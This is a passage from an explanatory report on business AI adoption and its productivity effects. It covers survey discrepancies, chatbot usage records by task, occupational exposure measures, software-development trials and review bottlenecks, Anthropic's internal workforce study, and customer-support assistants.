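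The British survey and a survey of executives seem to conflict on how often firms gain from AI. Half of the British adopters reported a modest increase in productivity, and 24% reported lower costs. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, yet 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years and more than 90% reported none on employment. Even if the other 11% of executives, who reported a productivity effect, all worked at firms using AI, they would represent only about 16% of those firms.

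The questions explain at least some of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues defined labour productivity as sales per employee, which stays the same if a worker finishes a report an hour early and the firm sells nothing extra. A British manager asked about productivity in general might well count that hour. The executives also used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, but they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years.

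### Why the rates run from 18% to 78%

Most of the figures in this table describe the same few months, yet they differ more than fourfold.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, from Bonney and colleagues | US firms, each counted once | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | US firms, by number of staff | AI in any business function | 32% |
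| Real-Time Population Survey, from Allen | US workers | Generative AI for their own work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, from Allen | US executives, weighted by employment | AI in the firm | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | AI in the firm | 69% |
| British government study, from Ingham | UK businesses | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| Ramp index, from the St. Louis Fed | Ramp's customers, September 2026 | A payment to an AI company | over 50% |

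Firm size is the easiest cause to measure. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of employment. In Willison's chart of BTOS data to October 2026, about 41% of these large firms used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. Counting employees instead of firms therefore raises the adoption rate a lot. Allen thinks differences of this kind probably explain more of the spread than anything else.

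Weighting explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two business surveys, though. It raises the BTOS figure from 18% to 32%, compared with 78% in the survey of executives. The remaining 46 points must have other causes.

About one in ten BTOS respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. The Bureau keeps these firms in the total, and leaving them out would raise the 18% figure only to about 20%. How respondents define use probably matters more. The Bureau designed its original question to pick up substantial use, and Allen suggests that firms may still read the new one that way. An owner who asked a chatbot to soften one letter, for example, might not count that as using AI in a business function. Executives may instead be inclined to report use, because boards and investors now expect it of them.

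The BTOS appears to miss some AI use. Firms that reported using AI accounted for only 32% of employment in the BTOS, yet 41% of workers in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work. If both surveys were accurate and covered the same people and tools, the first figure would be at least as high as the second. The worker survey also covers groups outside the BTOS, such as government employees, which may explain part of the gap, but some employers evidently don't know what their staff use or don't count it. Bonney and colleagues found direct signs of this, with workers using AI in their tasks at 23% of firms but only 18% of firms reporting that they used it in a business function.

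These problems affect the levels more than the order of the sectors. Finance and professional services also stand out in surveys of workers, with 63% and 62% of their workers using generative AI for work in late 2025. Healthcare is the main exception, because its rank depends on whether one counts firms, workers or payments.

### What customers of one AI company say holds them back

Interviews give some idea of what happens after a firm starts using AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies. All were Anthropic customers, so the study cannot explain why other firms never start. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the companies were all in the United States and that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. They ranged from AI start-ups and hedge funds to manufacturers and trucking companies.

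Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise people's roles. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes some of the obstacles, including that staff had little reason to share what they had learned. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that workers were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A survey of that company's sales per employee would show no gain, even though the tool saved time.

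Staff at other companies lost time reading and checking AI output. At one, heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written documents that staff nicknamed "Claude grenades", including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. Each took seconds to write, but working out what the sender wanted could take more than ten minutes. At another company, the chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. A software company could easily have both problems, since neither involves physical work.

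A former airport operations manager used AI to build a vehicle tracker, and a chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience used it to build a program that monitors filtration rates. Tools like these could bring AI into physical businesses without robots, but they raise a different difficulty, because someone has to maintain them. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way but gave up after working out the cost. Unlike a software company, a plumbing company usually has no one on staff who can repair such a program after its author leaves. It would have this disadvantage even if its work weren't physical.

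## What usage records show, task by task

A survey can show that a plumbing company uses AI, but usually not whether the owner asked about an overdue invoice or a leaking valve. The companies that run the chatbots can find out from the conversations, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all sorted large samples of them by task. Their studies all show that people use chatbots far less for hands-on work than for office work, but their estimates of how much of the use is coding differ.

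### How software sorts the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the companies have software sort the conversations. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models in April 2026. A filter removes contact details and other identifying information. A classifier (a program that assigns labels) separates work from other use, and a language model writes a short summary of each conversation. The software then groups similar summaries, discards any group with fewer than ten users, and matches the remaining work-related groups to occupations and tasks in O*NET. A plumber's question about why a new valve keeps dripping might become "diagnosing a faulty valve" and be matched to one of the plumber's repair tasks.

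*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies conversations with Copilot Chat, the assistant that comes with Microsoft's office software, by 332 broad work activities instead of individual tasks. One conversation can count towards several activities, and the classifier labels the user's goal separately from what Copilot does. In one study, OpenAI's classifier gave each message a single main activity, using up to nine earlier messages as context, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*.

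Any of these systems can pick the wrong label. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which used public ChatGPT conversations, found more use in protective services, the group that includes police officers and firefighters, than Anthropic had. The paper traced this to translation requests, which its software had matched to that group. Google tested its classifiers on artificial conversations with known labels and against human raters. It judged them at least as good as human experts, but warns that results for single occupations are less certain than those for broad groups.

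Even a correct label describes the task, not the person doing it. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 23% were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. If the owner of the plumbing company uses Claude to write a small program that tracks the vans, that use will appear in the records as software work. In any figure that includes personal use, a homeowner who uses AI for help fixing a tap may be counted as a plumber.

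### Why coding's share varies so much

The Anthropic Economic Index has tracked the use of Claude since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) matched 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, to computer and mathematical occupations. In a later edition, their share of Claude use was roughly 30%, though they account for only about 4% of US jobs. Transport, food preparation and construction make up a smaller share of Claude sessions than of jobs.

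This comparison is loose because the conversations come from around the world and many are unrelated to paid work. In February, 42% were personal and another 12% were coursework, so the 35% could include students' programming homework. Even if all the coursework were programming, subtracting it would leave 23%, nearly six times the employment share, though that figure would still include hobby projects.

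Coding is also moving from Claude.ai conversations to Claude's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Computer and mathematical tasks rose from 44% of API traffic in August 2025 to 46% in November, while their share of Claude.ai conversations fell from a peak of 40% in March to 34% (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, their API share was 14% higher than in August. Anthropic links this shift to Claude Code, its coding agent, which works through the API.

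API requests usually involve less back-and-forth with a person, so the move suggests that developers are handing over more of their coding instead of just getting help with it. But the evidence is mixed, because the automated share of all API traffic fell sharply between November and February. Claude Code also splits each job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately, so coding's share of API requests can grow faster than its share of finished jobs.

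Other companies' records contain much less coding. An OpenAI study of 1.5 million ChatGPT queries found that few people used it for coding and that more than 70% of queries were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Work accounts for 82% to 89% of Microsoft Copilot Chat use, but programming is only one of several categories that together make up about 20% of prompts. Looking for information and improving existing text make up almost 60%.

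Much of the disagreement probably arises because some of the data leave out the tools developers use for coding. OpenAI's regular data on individual ChatGPT accounts exclude Codex, its coding agent, and Microsoft's study excludes GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) that OpenAI's enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Not all of that was code, since firms also use agents for other work. Among messages from its enterprise customers' software and data teams, OpenAI found that almost half were about coding.

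Coding's share also depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. In work-related Claude conversations, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth of the median. One app therefore uses as many tokens as fifteen explanations but counts as a single conversation. Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks. Counting conversations thus understates software's share of Claude's work and overstates pharmacy's.

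None of these percentages represents AI use in the whole economy, because each company attracts different customers. The low share of physical work is a more reliable finding, since it appears at companies with quite different users. Like Anthropic, Iscenko and colleagues found that computing makes up a larger share of AI use than of US employment, while transport and food preparation make up a smaller one. Home health and personal care aides were among the occupations furthest below their share of jobs. However, Google's task data leave out paid API requests, so they miss much of the AI built into other companies' software.

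### Exposure in theory and in practice

Anthropic bases theoretical exposure on ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's own measure of recorded use, observed exposure, counts a task only if it scored above 0 and enough people use Claude for it at work. Augmentative use gets half weight.

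A simplified, invented developer's job shows how the two measures can differ:

| Task | Share of working time | Recorded use of Claude | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40% | Frequent, automated | 40% | 40% |
| Writing user guides | 20% | Frequent, augmentative | 20% | 10% |
| Designing features | 25% | Too rare to count | 25% | 0% |
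| Installing equipment on site | 15% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 85% | 50% |

In March 2026, Anthropic put theoretical exposure for computer and mathematical occupations at 94% and observed exposure at 33%, so recorded use was about a third of what the ratings suggested was possible. But because augmentative use counts at half weight, the tasks for which people use Claude could take up anywhere from 33% to 66% of working time. A task also counts once its use passes a threshold, even if many developers still do it by hand. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, 75%, but this does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work.

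Anthropic charts construction, repair, healthcare support and personal care but gives no percentages for them. It reports that 30% of US workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including motorcycle mechanics, cooks, dishwashers and dressing-room attendants. Theoretical measures also rank the trades low. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a comparison of seven exposure measures by the Budget Lab at Yale. The measures differed most on highly exposed jobs but agreed strongly that plumbers had minimal exposure. Construction and maintenance jobs also scored fairly low.

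Some motorcycle mechanics may use Claude even though Anthropic's measure shows zero for them. Their conversations may be too few to pass the threshold, or may concern tasks that the raters scored 0. The ratings date from early 2023, when models could do much less. If the raters thought a model could not help someone inspect a worn part, the measure would ignore any later use of Claude for that. Only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks that scored 0, so leaving them out hardly affects the overall results, but it could matter for an occupation in which most tasks are physical.

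### Asking about physical work

Google's study has no such filter, and it finds some use in manual jobs. Manual tasks make up 28% of O*NET tasks but only about 5% of work-related Gemini interactions. More than ten thousand conversations matched car mechanics' tasks, such as testing components, rewiring systems and checking parts for wear. These conversations involved images or video more than twice as often as the average work conversation. Some of the users may have been amateurs repairing their own cars, because a classifier can't always distinguish them from mechanics.

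People who asked Gemini about manual tasks overwhelmingly wanted information or instruction. A mechanic who photographs a worn belt may get a diagnosis in seconds but still has to fit a new belt. A nurse might ask for a drug's maximum dose before injecting it. A classifier could match that question to the task of administering medicines, even though the model only supplied a fact and the nurse does all the work with the patient.

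Microsoft's method partly deals with this problem, because it could record giving the medicine as the nurse's goal and providing information as Copilot's action. However, its summary score for each occupation averages user goals and AI actions, so physical goals could still raise the score of a job in which AI only gives advice.

Many AI conversations about health don't come from health workers. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) found that health was the most common topic among people using its consumer Copilot on their phones. OpenAI lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work uses of individual ChatGPT accounts in early 2026, but Counts and colleagues found that documenting and recording information made up a smaller share of Copilot use than the number of people who do such work would suggest. Neither of these last two sources covers AI built into medical-records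 software. In both, AI helps with the paperwork of care, which is already digital.

### The official exposure categories

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began placing occupations in four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* draws on three theoretical measures and two based on usage, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft. BLS ranked 831 occupations on each measure, estimating some missing values. It took each occupation's median rank on the theoretical measures and its median rank on the usage measures, then used an algorithm to group occupations with similar results. Nordqvist gives firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners as examples of low exposure, and web developers and customer service representatives as examples of very high exposure.

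The categories show only how occupations compare with each other. If AI use doubled in every occupation, the ranks and categories would stay the same. They cannot show how far plumbing is behind software or whether the gap is closing. BLS also warns that the categories do not predict productivity or distinguish automation from augmentation.

The five measures agree partly because some of them rely on the same definitions or ratings. Two of the three theoretical measures use the same definition of exposure, and Anthropic's usage measure counts only tasks that one of those two rates as feasible. All three theoretical measures are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. Updated ratings would probably raise the scores for software work more than those for plumbing.

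### From use to benefit

Heavier use in these records does not necessarily mean a larger gain. A developer who asks Claude to fix the same bug six times generates more records than one who gets a working answer on the first try.

Figures on automation are also hard to compare. Anthropic classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automated. Google found that attempts to automate a whole task made up less than 10% of Gemini conversations about non-routine thinking work and more than a quarter of those about routine thinking work. The definitions explain at least part of the difference. Anthropic counts an instruction such as "translate this document" as automation, but Google counts a conversation only if the user wants AI to carry out the O*NET task, or a major part of it, from start to finish.

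Anthropic's survey comes closer to measuring benefit, because Anthropic asked users directly. Of those who answered, 86% said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. But Anthropic left out people who rarely used Claude, people who had tried Claude and given up had little reason to answer, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing, so the results can't show what an average plumber or carer would gain.

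Respondents in occupations with low and high exposure to AI expected it to take on about the same additional share of their work over the next year. This seems at odds with the idea that physical tasks limit what a language model can do. However, Anthropic's example from construction is a manager, whose job includes a lot of planning and paperwork.

Anthropic also asked Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 4 points more often when Anthropic compared similar tasks, models and countries. If this reflects learning, sectors that adopt AI later may gain less at first, as the explanation based on delay predicts. But people who found Claude useful were also more likely to keep using it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the tool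 to some workers at random and measure the work they finish.

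## Experiments and field data from software development

Researchers have run such trials with software developers, and the early results conflicted. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large American company. Each company gave a random selection of its developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review before they join the main program). The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with gains from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

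METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in a smaller trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to Fortune, the developers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The 86% of Claude users who told Anthropic AI made them faster could be making the same mistake.

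Both results can be right. Cui and colleagues counted everything a developer submitted over a period of ordinary work at a large company, so their measure would include extra tasks that developers had time for because of AI. METR timed single tasks by people who knew their code very well and may have had little use for suggestions. Both trials tested tools that are now obsolete.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

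METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. A job that takes ten hours without AI would have taken the returning developers almost twelve hours with it in early 2025, and a little over eight in the second trial. But the confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

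METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer said it would be painful to spend 20 hours on a job that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has four tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves eight hours on one of them and half an hour on each of the others. AI saves 9.5 hours out of 40, or 24%. If the developer withholds the task with the eight-hour saving from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

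METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

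Other methods avoid the refusals but have other problems. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, but these figures are again self-assessments. METR has also had a language model read records of agents' work and estimate how long a person would have needed. In METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of those made by METR's staff, so a large estimated saving could actually be no saving.

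### How much code AI writes, and how much more gets written

AI's share of new code is easier to measure than the time it saves. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on 170,000 developers, that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions US contributors put on GitHub at the end of 2024. Developers who adopted AI contributed only 3.6% more code per quarter. If people had kept writing as much as before and all the AI-written functions had been additional, output would have risen by about 40%. Most AI-written code therefore seems to have replaced code people would otherwise have written themselves. Developers may have spent the saved time on other work or on checking, which would not be included in a count of contributions.

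Agents have spread quickly since then. According to METR, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of all GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) by February 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. These figures and the 29% do not form a trend, because the 29% is a share of functions, METR's figure is a share of commits, and Anthropic's is a share of projects.

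The most detailed evidence on output comes from a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests involved AI, and the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

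AI did not necessarily cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the firm's April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% as soon as developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

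The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, though, so busy people may have used it more. The simplest method gives an average gain of 42% over the whole period. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started give gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

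A target can also encourage people to inflate the number. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it. At the business-software firm, the obvious way to inflate the number would have been to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

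Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a change too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial may have found a slowdown partly because its developers worked on mature projects. Since much of the world's software is old, gains on new code will overstate what a typical bank or hospital can expect.

The tools were cheap relative to developers' pay. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, while the average US wage for computer occupations was about $10,000 a month. Even a 14% rise in useful output would cover that spending, provided the extra code did not create too much work for others.

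### Two programs rewritten by agents

Some engineers have reported much larger gains from rewriting an existing program in another language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days while one engineer supervised. That is an average of almost 49,000 original lines a day, more than anyone could type or read closely.

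GitHub's project was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The total is roughly what an average worker in a computer occupation earns in a year. The engineer estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

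Neither project had a comparison group, and the year or two is the engineer's guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. Companies are also more likely to publicise a rewrite that succeeds than one they abandon. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub owns Copilot, so both companies had a commercial reason to advertise what AI can do. Even if the engineer's guess were twice the true figure, the saving would still be far larger than any the trials found.

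Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Nobody has to ask customers what they want or settle design disagreements. Customers may notice little at first, since a successful rewrite does what the old program did. The owner gains later, if the new version is faster, safer or easier to change.

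### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR also tests models without human partners. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, because the ten hours are the time a person would need.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks.

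The exact task lengths are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test such a model properly. The January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the other times.

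If an agent succeeds half the time, a company also has to check its work and redo the failures. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take 27 hours by hand, spends three hours checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The task then takes the developer an average of 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours, a saving of 39%. If checking takes 13.5 hours, the developer saves no time.

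Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software companies make similar judgements when they decide which feature to build or whether a design will still make sense in five years.

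Work inside companies also seems to be harder for models than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time. It compares the lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work with estimates on METR's scale. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from a general index of model ability, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions, while a company's tasks often depend on things that only its staff know.

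### From more code to more software

Before customers can use new code, somebody has to review it, test it, combine it with the rest of the product and release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked these steps for more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. In both studies, most of the gain from AI disappeared before release.

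| Study | Tools | Extra code | Extra finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% more commits | 20% more releases |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same, plus autonomous agents | 180% more commits | 30% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | Agents | 30% more lines, 23% more pull requests | No significant change in completed tasks or projects |

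The 20% figure for releases comes from an account by Quartz (2026), which also reports that lines written rose by 741%. Chen and Stratton's estimates are smaller partly because they cover whole companies, including developers who never opened the tool. Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents raised finished output by more than 12%. They also checked whether companies were completing harder tasks rather than more tasks, and found no sign of this.

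Neither study assigned the tools at random. A developer may adopt an agent just before a busy period, which would exaggerate the effect on commits. But this timing would not easily explain why releases rose so much less than commits among the same people, so the difference between the two effects is more trustworthy than the size of either one.

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall by how poorly AI and human effort replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort. With AI effort A, human effort H and equal weights, which are assumed here for illustration, that elasticity gives

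output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten instead raises it by 26%, and any further increase in A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The company can then grow only by adding human effort or by finding a way for AI to do what people still do.

Much of the human effort goes into review. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers more often sent code back for changes. Suppose the five developers at the software company used to submit 50 pull requests a month and could review 60. If AI raises submissions by 46%, to 73, the company can still merge only 60, a gain of 20%, and the backlog grows by 13 a month.

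The company that He and colleagues studied kept its review queue moving by changing how it reviewed code. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The company did not reverse changes more often than before, which suggests that quality held up. But someone usually has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, and weak design or a hidden security flaw might take years to cause trouble.

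Automated testing only partly reduces reviewers' work. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The companies' tests and code scanners caught specific faults but could not establish that a program did what its owner intended. Seven of the companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents narrow tasks, and one ran several agents together. At one of the four, agents that reviewed code had reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. Two participants said that for complex or specialised tasks, writing the code from scratch was quicker than checking the AI's version line by line.

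Security review adds to the delay because a reviewer has to imagine what an attacker might try, whereas a test usually checks behaviour that someone thought to specify. Some of the companies kept confidential code off outside servers, so they had to use smaller, weaker models. One company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to review code. All of these obstacles arise in work done entirely on a screen.

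Even released software may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found that as coding became cheaper, the number of new apps rose moderately, but the total time people spent using apps did not rise. New apps may mostly have drawn people away from old ones, though users could still have gained if the new apps were better. In an article from MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

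### A company with more agents than staff

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in reorganising its work around agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Agent hours measure activity, and an agent may spend an hour on something a person would do in ten minutes or never do at all.

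Measured output rose too. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025, and Anthropic also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code after they started. Engineers deleted or reversed AI-written code no more often than human-written code. The researchers acknowledge that the engineers were not randomly selected. Anthropic's staff also have unusual skills, early access to new models and an employer that sells the tool.

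Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions passed while an agent waited for a person to respond. A model that worked instantly would therefore shorten the average session by only a fifth, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Employees can run several sessions at once, but they still have to answer each agent. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

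Employees' work changed as a result. Managing and monitoring agents grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's rapid growth, but meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9%.

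Total employment at Anthropic still grew. Roughly a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Chen and Stratton found no measurable effect of agents on total employment across the 718 companies they studied, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Anthropic may be an early example of what other companies will do, or it may be an exception.

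Outside researchers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Hochstein (2026) objects more specifically, in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, that the study's researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If the agents are waiting because their next task is not worth anyone's attention, replying to them faster would produce little beyond more code.

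METR's separate assessment comes closer to measuring what Anthropic is trying to produce, which is better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. If the estimate is right, the gain is very large for a whole company, though still much smaller than the fivefold rise in commits. The two figures have different starting points, and AI research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run, however fast their code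 is written.

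## Customer service, online retail and small specialised software firms

Programmers may gain from AI because their work is digital, or because of something particular to code, such as automatic tests. Customer support and online shopping help separate these explanations. Both happen almost entirely on screens, but there is no similar automatic test for whether a customer has understood the refund policy.

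### Suggestions for support staff

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers a tool that came out before ChatGPT. The study followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American maker of business software. Mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

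Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget limited the number of licences, so people in the same team started in different months. The study therefore compared changes in output between workers with and without the tool. Managers chose who went first, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In the raw data, workers who later received the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it.

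The assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. Chats became shorter, and workers handled more of them at once and resolved a slightly larger share. Newer and less skilled workers gained about 30%. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

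This pattern fits the way the tool's maker trained it. The training data marked which conversations had gone well and which came from top performers, so novices received suggestions resembling what the best workers would write. Workers also learned from the suggestions. When the software failed, people who had been using it still did better than before they had it. That matters in an industry where, by one estimate, 60% of staff leave each year.

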